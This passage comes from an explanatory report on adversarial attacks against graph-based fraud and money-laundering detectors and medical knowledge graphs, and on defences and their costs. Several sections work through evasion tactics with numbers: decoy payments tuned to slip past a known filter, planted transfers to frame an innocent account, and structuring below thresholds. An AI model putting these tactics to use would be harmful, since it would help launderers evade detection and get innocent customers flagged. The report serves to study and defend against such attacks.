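The Treasury answered questions about dusting on 13 September 2022, five weeks after the sanctions. Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds* quotes its guidance: "Technically, OFAC’s regulations would apply to these transactions." Recipients therefore had to report the money as blocked property, and report it again each year if they still held it. They might also need a licence to use it. But OFAC would not prioritise punishing late reports from recipients who had no other connection with sanctions. The Treasury amended this guidance in November, according to the law firm Orrick (2022).

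The guidance reduced the risk for recipients but didn't remove their duty to report the payments. The investor David Hoffman, a plaintiff alongside Coin Center, had received such a payment at his public address. The complaint points out that anyone could send him more, and that each payment would create a new duty to report. It also claims that recipients faced criminal liability whatever their intentions. TRM Labs gives a more moderate account, in which civil penalties don't depend on whether the person knew about the violation, but a criminal prosecution has to meet a much higher standard.

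The sanctions ended after a different group of users sued. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can change are not the property of a foreign person or organisation, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the court. It presented the removal as its own choice rather than a result of the ruling. The users feared that the department wanted to keep the option of sanctioning the service again, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. One of the founders remained on the list.

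The ledger still records the 0.1 ether sent to Sun, but the address that sent it has not been under sanctions since the removal in March 2025. A screening rule that checks the current list adjusts at once. A model trained on labels from 2023 would not, so its owner would have to correct the labels and retrain it.

### Frozen accounts and lookalike addresses

A bank that freezes every account linked to stolen money would have the same problem as Aave. Suppose a fraudster spends stolen money at a market stall, and a bank traces it and freezes the stallholder's account. The fraudster only wanted the goods, so the freeze is an accident. If a competitor had sent the stolen money to get the stall closed, the freeze would be a successful attack, but the bank's records could show an identical transfer. An investigator would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as messages between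 the people involved or repeated payments like this to the same business. A bank at least knows its customers' names and can return the money, which is harder on Ethereum.

Fraudsters on public blockchains also plant payments to mislead people rather than screening rules. In address poisoning, a fraudster creates an address with the same first and last characters as one the victim often pays. The fraudster then sends the victim a tiny sum, or fakes a transfer, so that the lookalike appears in the victim's payment history. Because people rarely compare whole addresses, the victim may later copy the lookalike from the history and send the next real payment to the fraudster.

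Such transfers also add false signals to the network data because they connect people who have no business with each other. In the simple scoring model used earlier, where half of an account's score comes from the mean of its neighbours, an innocent account with a value of 0.1 and four neighbours at 0.1 scores 0.10. Six planted transfers from addresses with a value of 1 raise the neighbours' mean to 0.64 and the account's score to 0.37, which is still below the alarm threshold of 0.5 but much closer to a false alarm.

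The fraudster may benefit too. The tiny transfers are meant to deceive the victims, but the ordinary accounts that receive them also act as decoys and lower the lookalike address's own score. Ignoring very small transfers would remove many of these links, but also small payments that an investigation might need.

### Do launderers know the bank's thresholds?

Launderers have adapted to published rules before. Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting large sums to stay below the reporting threshold, which is called smurfing or structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Banks now also set their own secret thresholds. A launderer who learned one, perhaps from a corrupt employee, could keep every payment just below it.

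Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs of this at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. They reasoned that a launderer who knows the threshold will keep payments just below it, because much smaller payments would mean more work for no extra safety. If the threshold had leaked, there should therefore be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above it.

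To measure this, the researchers sorted the payments by size and fitted a smooth curve to those well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many payments there should be close to the threshold if nobody is avoiding it. They then calculated

share manipulated = (observed − expected, just below) + (expected − observed, just above)

with every quantity as a share of all payments. For example, suppose that the curve predicts 1,000 payments just below the threshold and 800 just above it, out of 50,000. If the bank finds 1,300 and 650, the formula gives (300 + 150) / 50,000, or 0.9%. The researchers recalculated the result on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted it as evidence of smurfing only if at least 95% of the results were above zero.

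They first tested the method on simulated payments. When they split up 0.5% of the payments, it detected the smurfing in every version of the test. At 0.1%, it missed the smurfing entirely in a set of 50,000 payments, but detected it in two of three versions on a set of 250,000.

They then applied it to two types of real payment from 2019, about 50,000 of one and 250,000 of the other, and found no evidence of smurfing at either threshold. The highest of the five estimates was 0.12%, for the larger set, with a lower limit of −0.01%. This narrowly missed counting as evidence, but the other two estimates for the same payments were negative.

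The result is more convincing for the larger set than for the smaller one. One of the smaller set's estimates was −3.22%, so the curve fitted the real payments poorly near the threshold. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of the payments raised the equivalent estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the real data could have contained that much smurfing without the estimate rising above zero. The larger set's estimates were all within half a percentage point of zero, so smurfing on that scale would probably have been visible.

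The bank later dropped the threshold for the smaller set, which allowed another check. If launderers had been staying below the threshold, the distribution of payment sizes should have changed once it was gone. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). But the test was weak, because at about 4,000 such payments a month, an estimate based on the 2019 figures, it would reliably detect only changes affecting more than about 3% of them. Comparing two months of data gave almost the same result. Longer periods did differ significantly, which the researchers attribute to Denmark's COVID-19 lockdown.

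Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only launderers who know the threshold and stay close to it. Someone who guesses that €900 is safe when the threshold is €5,000 would leave no excess near €5,000. The study is therefore some evidence that Spar Nord's thresholds hadn't leaked, but it doesn't show that launderers make no effort to avoid detection.

Launderers who split payments to stay below a bank's alert threshold can become easier for a graph model to detect. In the five-account network at the start of this report, A sends €900 to each of three intermediaries, who pass most of it on to E. If the bank's threshold were €1,000, splitting €2,700 this way would avoid an alert on any single payment, but it would also create a scatter-gather pattern, which a GNN can learn to recognise. Jensen and colleagues write that many banks' systems still rely on simple thresholds. A system that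 checked only individual payments against a threshold would miss the pattern.

### What the companies keep secret

Spar Nord's secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the study. The researchers did not reveal the thresholds or even whether the payments were cash deposits, transfers or card purchases. All their graphs show simulated data, because the shape of the real data might have helped a criminal guess the type of payment. They published their program, so another bank can run the same test, but nobody outside Spar Nord can repeat it on the original payments.

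Cryptocurrency sites can be just as secretive about their blocking rules. Wang and colleagues found that Uniswap and TRM Labs did not intend to publish their blocking method or data, although Uniswap had reportedly blocked 253 addresses. Aave let users check whether it would block them, but did not disclose how it decided. Because the payments are public, outsiders can count those from Tornado Cash, but they cannot tell how many innocent people the sites turned away.

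## What does a false prediction cost in finance?

When a bank's model misses an illicit payment, a victim may lose money or a launderer may keep criminal proceeds. When it flags an honest payment, a customer may lose access to an account. An attack meant only to hide crime can also cause false alarms, because a bank that notices it is missing more crime may respond by flagging more payments, including honest ones.

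### One million payments

In an example with invented numbers, a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its model catches 90% of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones. That gives 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so the precision is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

Eleven of every twelve alerts are false, although the model wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments. Honest payments are so common that 1% of them is about ten times the number of criminal payments in the data.

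Now suppose that launderers disguise their payments and recall falls from 90% to 72%. The model misses 280 illicit payments instead of 100. The bank then lowers its alert threshold until the model catches 900 again, and false alarms double.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | After the bank lowers the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments caught | 900 | 720 | 900 |
| Illicit payments missed | 100 | 280 | 100 |
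| Legitimate payments flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

The lower threshold catches 180 more illicit payments but also raises 9,990 more false alarms, or more than 55 for each extra catch. Before the attack, the bank had about 11 false alarms per catch.

By the end, the launderers are no better off than before the attack, but the bank still flags honest customers' payments twice as often, and its staff must review the extra alerts. An attack aimed at evasion can therefore burden people whose accounts the attacker never touched.

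A real bank's numbers could be better or worse. Heijmans and colleagues measured a drop of up to a fifth in PR-AUC, not in recall. A bank that retrained its model might also recover some of the lost performance without lowering the threshold. But it would have to notice the attack, which is harder with laundering than with fraud because no victim complains.

### Who pays for a missed fraud?

Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that the UK is the only country that makes banks reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. UK figures therefore show unusually clearly who pays when a bank misses a fraud.

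Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Its members, who supply the data, also reported stopping £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which the customer never approved the payment. That was 70p of every £1 criminals tried to take this way.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the customer makes the payment because a fraudster has lied about who will receive it or what it is for. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, so the bank needs other evidence, such as the recipient's links to other accounts. Seers reported that losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, and that banks returned £354.3 million to victims.

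Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so a missed £10,000 scam costs each about £5,000. Over the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the country's payments regulator (PSR, 2026).

That rate leaves out many losses. The rules don't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, for example, and banks can reject a claim if the customer was too careless, so a victim can still bear most of the loss. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, counts all confirmed APP fraud and puts the rate at 65%, up from 54% before the rules. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record their data differently.

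Frontier Economics also estimates that APP fraud fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rules took effect. UK Finance reported a 19% rise, but it dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when it happened. Some of the 2025 losses in UK Finance's figures therefore come from older investment scams whose victims took a long time to notice. UK Finance fairly objects that Frontier Economics' method misses recent scams that take this long to notice, and Frontier Economics draws no conclusion about long-running scams.

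These totals include every successful payment fraud, whether or not the criminals manipulated any links, so they measure the cost of missed fraud in general rather than the cost of attacks on models.

When a bank misses a laundered payment, no customer asks for the money back, so the bank's main financial risk is a fine for weak controls. Such fines can reach billions, according to *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. But regulators don't set a fine for each missed payment, so a bank can't calculate the cost of one miss as it can with a scam.

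### How many alerts are false?

Articles about money-laundering detection often claim that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. The figure comes mostly from companies that sell ways to reduce false alerts. Irwin (2026), who works for the screening-software vendor Shufti, calls 95% an industry benchmark in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator’s problem* but gives no source. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on another vendor's website, attributes the range to a report by the consulting firm PwC. Neither article leads to the data behind the figure, so it remains an industry estimate.

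The estimate is plausible, though. In the example above, 91.7% of the alerts are false before the attack and 95.7% after the bank lowers its threshold. About 80 to 89% of the alerts that Paladini and colleagues' detectors raised on bank transfers were false.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how rare the crime is as well as on how good the detector is, so a high share doesn't prove that the detector is bad. If only 500 of the million payments were illicit, 95.7% of the same model's alerts would be false even without an attack. Banks also can't be sure which alerts are false, because an investigator may dismiss an alert about a real launderer, and the bank would then count it as false.

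Official UK figures cover a later stage, after someone at the bank has decided that a case looks suspicious. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, staff at banks and building societies sent 1,684,712 internal reports in 2024/25 to the officers who handle such suspicions. Those officers passed 620,872 of them, or 37%, to the National Crime Agency, down from 51% in 2019/20.

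The other 63% isn't a false-alert rate, because staff have usually dismissed many machine alerts before anyone writes an internal report. Passing a report to the agency also doesn't prove a crime. But the number of internal reports rose by 82% over those five years, while the number that reached the agency rose by only 32%, so a larger share of internal reports now goes no further than the bank.

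Over the same period, the number of UK staff in financial-crime roles at these firms rose from about 11,256 to 20,009 full-time equivalents. If an employee reviews four alerts an hour, the 9,990 extra false alarms in the example would take about 2,500 hours to review, and the bank would pay more than one person's annual salary for that work.

### Closed accounts and fraud markers

A false alarm may delay the customer only briefly, but it is much more serious if the bank closes the account. In 2024/25, UK banks and building societies ended their relationships with 473,556 customers for financial-crime reasons and refused 1,076,895 others, the FCA reports. In a longer series that covers slightly fewer firms, the annual number of dropped customers rose tenfold, from 45,091 in 2016/17 to 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026).

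Many of these customers were probably criminals, and the figures don't separate out the mistakes. *Bank account closures since 2016 skyrocket* (Dorrell, 2023) quotes an FCA spokesperson who suggested that closer monitoring might explain the rise. That could mean banks are catching more criminals, making more errors, or both.

Complaints provide some evidence of errors. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld a third of complaints about account closures in 2023–24, up from about a quarter in each of the previous three years, according to Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*. Customers with a good case are more likely to complain than launderers are, so the share of complaints upheld is not the share of all closures that are mistakes.

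Poor records make the mistakes harder to count. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) describes accounts being closed over vague concerns about financial crime, sometimes about a whole group of customers. Some firms recorded the reason for large numbers of refusals and closures as "other".

Losing one account can make it hard to open another. There is no universal right to a bank account in the UK (Mortgage Solutions, *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs*, 2023). Nine institutions must offer basic accounts to people who can't get an ordinary one, but they can still refuse people over suspected financial crime. A customer who is wrongly suspected can therefore be refused a basic account as well.

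A fraud marker lets other banks see that one bank suspects a customer. Cifas, a non-profit with nearly 800 member organisations, runs a shared database. Members added more than 444,000 cases to it in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). More than 106,000 of these cases involved misuse of an account or similar product, 43% more than in 2024.

A wrong marker could also harm other people, because a GNN that learns from such markers may give higher suspicion scores to anyone who has dealt with the customer.

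In July 2025, an 18-year-old opened an account with Zopa Bank to sell tickets. He received £140 a day later and spent it immediately. After the sender disputed the payment, Zopa closed the account and filed a marker against the teenager without hearing his side. He said the marker had affected the financing of his education.

In 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service ordered Zopa to remove the fraud marker against the ticket seller. A marker requires clear evidence of fraud, and the ombudsman thought this could well be a dispute between a buyer and a seller. Zopa had some grounds for concern, since it had received other fraud reports about his ticket sales. He got no compensation because he hadn't provided enough evidence of how the marker affected him. The decision mentions no software, but a model could easily make the same mistake, because money that arrives and leaves at once is also typical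 of a mule account, which criminals use to pass on stolen funds.

In another case, Think Money recorded a marker by mistake in 2022, and the customer did not complain until August 2025. The company deleted the marker, and the Financial Ombudsman Service set his compensation at £250.

### A filter that froze unemployment benefits

Software's role is well documented in a much larger case from the US. Bank of America paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards in 12 states. If a customer reported a payment they hadn't made, staff might check where it took place, look at footage from the cash machine or call the customer.

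These reports surged in the summer of 2020. Identity thieves had stolen from many of the cardholders, but criminals were also filing false reports to get more money, according to *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

On 28 September 2020, the bank introduced an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and usually froze the account, according to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits. In an internal presentation, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of each account, but called this "unmanageable" because of the volume.

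Over about eight months, the bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from customers it had wrongly denied. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their car. Until March 2021, the bank generally told Californians to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, lawyer, legal-aid group or the media.

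In July 2022, the CFPB ordered the bank to repay the claims it had wrongly rejected, pay each affected customer a lump sum for the harm, and let customers apply for more. It also banned the bank from freezing such accounts based only on a filter's result. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and a second regulator fined it $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The case resembles the example with a million payments, although the filter used simple rules instead of a graph model and nobody had manipulated any links. Criminals' false reports added to a workload the bank couldn't handle, the bank switched to a cruder test, and honest customers lost access to their money.

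### Why a bank may block too much

A bank that considers only its own costs should block a payment if

p × L > (1 − p) × c

where p is the probability that the payment is illicit, L is what the bank loses by missing an illicit payment, and c is what the bank loses by blocking an honest one. Suppose that L is £1,000 and c is £10, mostly for staff time. The bank should then block any payment with a probability above 10 / 1,010, or about 1%.

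If a wrongful block also costs the customer £90, the total cost is £100. A bank that had to pay all of it would block only when the probability of fraud was above 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. Between 1% and 9%, blocking saves the bank money but leaves the bank and its customers worse off overall.

The UK's reimbursement rules raised L, especially for receiving banks, which now owe half of each eligible loss. Frontier Economics found that firms strengthened their controls on incoming payments as well as outgoing ones. A receiving bank that misses a £10,000 scam loses about £5,000. For the two wrong markers described above, banks paid £250 in compensation in one case and nothing in the other. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but a bank clearly has more financial reason to avoid missing a scam than to avoid placing a wrong marker.

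Closing an account can also be cheaper than monitoring it. Ledger Insights' *BIS report on AML uniformity*, an opinion piece, argues that a small company that trades abroad may cost a bank more to check than it pays in fees. It also describes an unnamed bank that botched the introduction of a new process, froze the accounts of hundreds of such companies as a result, and paid each of them £500.

Banks reply that people review the alerts and prevent most mistakes. The compliance chief of La Banque Postale, a French bank, told AlgorithmWatch that 17,000 to 20,000 people do this work in Paris alone. But Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told AlgorithmWatch that investigators err on the safe side because they don't want to be blamed if laundering comes to light later.

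Outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a program decided to freeze or close an account. Atilio Andrade, who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia, spent two years fighting freezes and closures. One bank had mislabelled his transfers as currency exchange, which banks consider riskier. Another denied using AI to close accounts. When reporters obtained documents describing its automated monitoring, the bank said algorithms were involved but a person always had the final say. AlgorithmWatch could not establish whether an algorithm had caused the closures.

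The evidence on how much the UK rules have increased over-blocking is mixed. Frontier Economics found more friction in some payments, mainly riskier ones such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, but little evidence of serious wider harm. The number of payments made through the system the rules cover also kept growing. A large enough error can also be expensive for the bank, as Bank of America's fines show, but the fines came almost two years after it introduced the filter.

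*Debanking in the digital age* (Butler, 2025) explains that banks also defend closures as protection against losses, penalties and crime. UK Finance complains that no other industry has to reimburse victims, although 66% of APP fraud starts online and another 17% through phone networks. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to reimbursement. If they did, the banks' L would fall, and so would their incentive to block doubtful payments.

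The FCA says banks must keep their controls proportionate to the risk and investigate frozen accounts within a reasonable time. In the US, an executive order of August 2025 requires banks to base decisions about accounts mainly on financial and risk-related criteria. The order may help a customer whose politics a bank dislikes, but not one whom a model has wrongly scored as a fraud risk.

The PSR plans a formal consultation on its rules in December 2026, partly because some victims still get nothing back, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). If the PSR makes banks reimburse more of these losses without making wrongful blocks more expensive for them, banks will have more reason to block legitimate payments.

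## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Stricter rules about sources exclude some true claims, filters discard some genuine links, and reviews take staff time. Claims and payments also need different defences. Somebody can check whether a claim is true, but confirming that a payment took place doesn't show whether it was deceptive.

### Checking the source

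The maintainers of a knowledge graph can record which paper each link came from and which person or program entered it. This record, called provenance, lets them find every link that depends on a retracted paper, but it doesn't keep false claims out of the graph. Checking the graph against a list of retractions removes very few genuine links. Reactome's curators removed only about 0.1% of their reactions after such a check. The check also misses most fakes, since journals have retracted only about one in 80 of the fabricated cancer papers that probably exist.

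A stricter rule accepts a claim only if two independent sources support it. Suppose 70 of a graph's 1,000 claims are false, and 60% of the true claims but only 10% of the false ones have a second source. The rule keeps 558 true claims and 7 false ones. The share of false claims falls from 7% to 1.2%, but the graph loses 372 true claims. Many of the lost claims would probably concern rare diseases and new drugs, which few people have studied.

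How well the rule works also depends on what counts as independent. The drug maker imagined earlier bought two fabricated papers, which would pass if the maintainers counted only papers. Requiring different authors and different patients would make the attack harder, though a paper mill could invent those too.

A milder option is to keep claims from a single source but give them less weight in training. In the earlier DistMult example, one training step on a false claim raised a drug's score for a disease from 0.26 to 0.985. At half weight, the step is half as long, the drug's embedding moves to (0.425, 0.3), and the score rises only to about 0.62. Genuine claims from a single paper would also have less effect. If the drug has no other links to counteract the false one, later steps will keep raising its score, so the lower weight may only slow the attack.

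None of this exposes a decoy payment. The bank can ask for other evidence, such as an invoice or proof of who controls the receiving account, but it can't do this for every €60 transfer.

### Filtering suspect links

A filter is designed to detect manipulated links from the graph itself. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes two common designs. One learns a corrected graph while training the model, because manipulated links tend to disturb patterns that real graphs share. The other gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, where attacks concentrate.

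The account from the earlier example has a value of 0.7 and neighbours with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. It avoids the alarm after six payments to decoy accounts with a value of 0. If a filter ignores any neighbour whose value differs from the account's own by more than 0.5, all six decoys drop out and the score returns to 0.70. But an owner who knows the rule can use decoys with a value of 0.2, which pass the filter. Sixteen of them lower the score to 0.50, just enough to avoid the alarm.

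A limit of 0.4 would stop those decoys, but it would also discard the genuine neighbour with a value of 0.2. Either limit can also hide a launderer when there is no attack. Without a filter, an account with a value of 0.3 and four neighbours with values of 0.9 scores 0.60 and triggers the alarm. With either limit, the filter removes all four neighbours, and the bank sees only the account's own value, which looks harmless.

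Medical graphs have the same problem. The strictest filter against Scorpius weakened the attack considerably but removed so many genuine links that ordinary predictions got worse. Yang and colleagues plan to try a classifier trained on labelled examples of malicious links. This classifier might discard fewer genuine links, but the examples would have to come from simulated attacks unless somebody finds real ones.

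In fraud detection, a filter can do more damage than the attack. Wu and colleagues compared several detectors before altering any data. The table shows each detector's AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Amazon reviewers | Medicare claims |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 0.830 | 0.694 |
| GAT, no special defence | 0.916 | 0.688 |
| Pro-GNN, learns a corrected graph | 0.791 | 0.571 |
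| RT-GCN, simplifies the graph | 0.976 | 0.534 |
| GLSGNN, their own defence | 0.967 | 0.730 |

RT-GCN did best on the Amazon reviewers but hardly better than chance on the Medicare claims. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Medicare network has too few links for some models to gather enough information. It has 89,218, compared with nearly 4.4 million in the Amazon network. The undefended GCN still scored 0.646 on the claims after the attacker altered 25% of the frauds, so an insurer would have been better off with no defence than with Pro-GNN or RT-GCN. Better tuning might narrow the gap, since Wu and colleagues were comparing other people's models with their own.

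*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) proposes rating each link by its resilience to small changes and pruning the least resilient ones. It reports substantially better GNN performance. But a true link can also have low resilience, so pruning can discard genuine information.

### A median instead of a mean

Robust aggregation keeps all the links but combines them in a way that a few odd values can't easily distort. The simplest version replaces the mean with the median, the middle value in a sorted list (or the point halfway between the two middle values). For the same account, with decoys that have a value of 0, the scores are:

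| Decoys | Score with the mean | Score with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The median is slightly more robust than the mean against one or two decoys, but it fails at the third, while the mean doesn't fail until the sixth. A median resists a few extreme values but follows the majority, and a launderer can create a majority with a few small payments.

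Somebody who wants to frame an innocent person can use the same weakness. An account with a value of 0.1 and four neighbours at 0.1 scores 0.10. If three addresses with a value of 1 send it money, the neighbours' median and the account's score stay the same, while using the mean would raise the score to 0.29. With five such addresses, the median rises to 1 and the score to 0.55, which causes a false alarm. With the mean, the score would be only 0.35.

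The median can also miss a launderer who uses no decoys. Suppose an account with a value of 0.7 deals with three launderers at 0.9 and four ordinary people at 0.1. It scores 0.57 with the mean but 0.40 with the median, because the launderers are outnumbered and their high values, which are the evidence against the account, don't affect the median.

A bank could make decoys more expensive by weighting each neighbour by the amount of money exchanged. If the account's four genuine payments were €900 each, six decoy payments of €10 each would hardly change its score. The owner would have to send €4,800 to accounts with a value of 0 to avoid the alarm. This would be a serious expense if the money went to strangers, but not if the gang secretly controlled the receiving accounts.

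GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of suspicious links, resisted attacks much better than an ordinary GCN in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark. But that result comes from a citation network, where false links are probably easier to recognise than in a payment network.

A median works better as a defence in medical graphs than in payment networks, at least for common drugs. An attacker would need hundreds of false claims to outnumber the genuine links of a well-studied drug, but only three to outnumber those of a disease with two links.

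### Training against attacks

Adversarial training doesn't need a rule about what a false link looks like. In Heijmans and colleagues' laundering experiment, it removed much of the damage and hardly changed ordinary PR-AUC. The main drawback for the bank is the extra computing time. Paladini and colleagues' related defence had a worse side effect, raising false alarms by at least 13%.

A bank can't know how many payments a launderer will redirect, so training against a weak attack needs to help against a stronger one. A network security study, *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), suggests that it can. It tested models that detect hackers from the traffic between computers. In some of the attacks, hijacked computers each made as many as 20 extra connections to randomly chosen computers. Models trained against weak attacks consistently did better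 than the original models, even against strong attacks.

More camouflage didn't always help those attackers. In one kind of attack, detection often improved again once they had added enough connections. New nodes affected the model only after the attackers had added more than 100. Heijmans and colleagues' results are less consistent, since training against a weak attack was enough on their small networks but not on the laundering data.

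The method suits payment networks better than knowledge graphs. An attack on a payment network can work at prediction time, so the bank can simulate one by altering the network and running the model. Most attacks on a knowledge graph work through training, so simulating one faithfully would mean retraining the model each time. Xi and colleagues trained their system on altered questions, which is easier, but this did not protect it against false facts in the graph.

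### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was not designed to defeat it. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence instead of reusing attacks planned on an ordinary GNN. Every defence was weaker than its developers had reported, against both evasion and poisoning, and an undefended GCN outperformed some of them. The accuracy of SVD-GCN, which keeps only the strongest patterns in a graph, fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

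*GPromptShield* (2026) explains why this happens. Most defences look for a property that separates manipulated links from genuine ones, such as a large difference between the linked nodes. An attacker who knows the property can avoid links that have it, as the account owner did by choosing decoys with a value of 0.2. The paper describes a detector trained on simulated malicious links instead, so nobody has to choose the property by hand. How well it works still depends on how closely those links resemble a real attacker's.

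Tests with informed attackers have become more common since then. Ngo and colleagues included attacks optimised directly against the defended model. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic versions of the graph to the training data. In one test, the attacker changed the final graph after the defence had added them, making changes equal in number to 25% of the links in the original graph. On Citeseer, a citation network, RGDM still did 3.9% better than SG-GSR, the defence it builds on. However, a bank can't tell from this comparison how much the attack reduced accuracy.

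Heijmans and colleagues' adversarial training passed a test on synthetic payments against an informed attacker, but the attacker used the same search method as the training program.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also collected the altered graphs from their attacks so that other researchers can run a quick first test. A model that fails on these graphs isn't robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

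### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change of up to k links can alter a particular prediction, whatever the attacker knows. The usual way to certify predictions against poisoning is to train many models on separate parts of the graph and combine their predictions by vote.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a defence called PGNNCert. A fixed formula assigns each link to one of, say, 50 groups. The program trains one model on each group, the models vote, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Since each link belongs to exactly one group, adding or deleting a link can change at most one model, and therefore at most one vote.

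Suppose that 36 models classify an account as suspicious and 14 as honest. If an attacker changes 10 links, the result is at worst 26 to 24, and the prediction stands. An eleventh change could produce a tie. In general, the prediction is safe against

k = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

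With 50 groups, k can't exceed 25, and it reaches 25 only if the vote is unanimous. Li and colleagues report maximums of 25 for classifying nodes and, with 60 groups, 30 for classifying whole graphs. Typical protection is weaker. The next table shows certified accuracy for two collections of protein graphs. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the models classify correctly and the proof covers.

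| Links changed | Proteins | DD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| 15 | 0% | 6.3% |

The defence also loses some accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. A GCN's accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 99% to 88% on AIDS, a collection of molecules, but it didn't fall on Citeseer. Training 50 or 60 models also takes roughly that many times as much computing.

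An actual attack may do less harm than the proof allows for. Li and colleagues used Metattack to make 40 changes to Cora-ML, more than the certificate covers, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. But this attack was mild, because 40 changes are about 0.5% of that network's links.

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) call PGNNCert's guarantee against link changes vacuous. They found that its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy of a model that ignores links altogether, which stays the same however many links an attacker changes.

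Splitting a graph leaves few links in each part. Cora-ML has about 8,000 links, so dividing them into 50 groups leaves about 160 per group, spread over nearly 3,000 papers. With 800 groups, each has about ten. Gosch and colleagues therefore add synthetic links. Within each group, a first model predicts the classes, the program links pairs of nodes that probably share a class, and a second model trains on the result. Accuracy without an attack is typically around 70% to 80%, compared with 79% for an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML.

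With 800 groups, the highest possible k is 400, which would cover the number of changes in several attacks in this report. Scorpius usually relied on one link, and Xi and colleagues' attack worked best with 50 to 100 false facts. Redirecting a payment counts as two changes because it removes one link and adds another. The 800 redirected payments in Heijmans and colleagues' strongest attack would therefore count as 1,600 changes, far above the limit, while the 80 in their milder attack would count as 160, within it.

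Those comparisons make the method look stronger than it is, because 400 is the maximum k and most predictions have a smaller one. The method also assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class, which is doubtful for launderers and honest customers. Its link certificate is too slow for a citation network of 169,343 papers, and a bank's network is much larger. Both certificates cover classification but not drug ranking. So neither currently protects a realistic medical graph or payment network.

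Certificates against wrong labels are closer to practical use. Gosch and colleagues' version works on that larger citation network, and it addresses a problem for banks, whose records still label missed frauds as "legitimate". But fraud is so rare that splitting the labels into groups is difficult. The first IBM network contains about 5,200 illicit payments, so each of 800 groups would get six or seven.

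### Reviewers, delays and appeals

Reviewers can't check every prediction, so they need to know which ones to check first. Wang and colleagues describe methods that estimate the uncertainty of a graph model's predictions. Where uncertainty is high, a laboratory could run extra experiments on a promising drug, and a bank could have staff examine an account.

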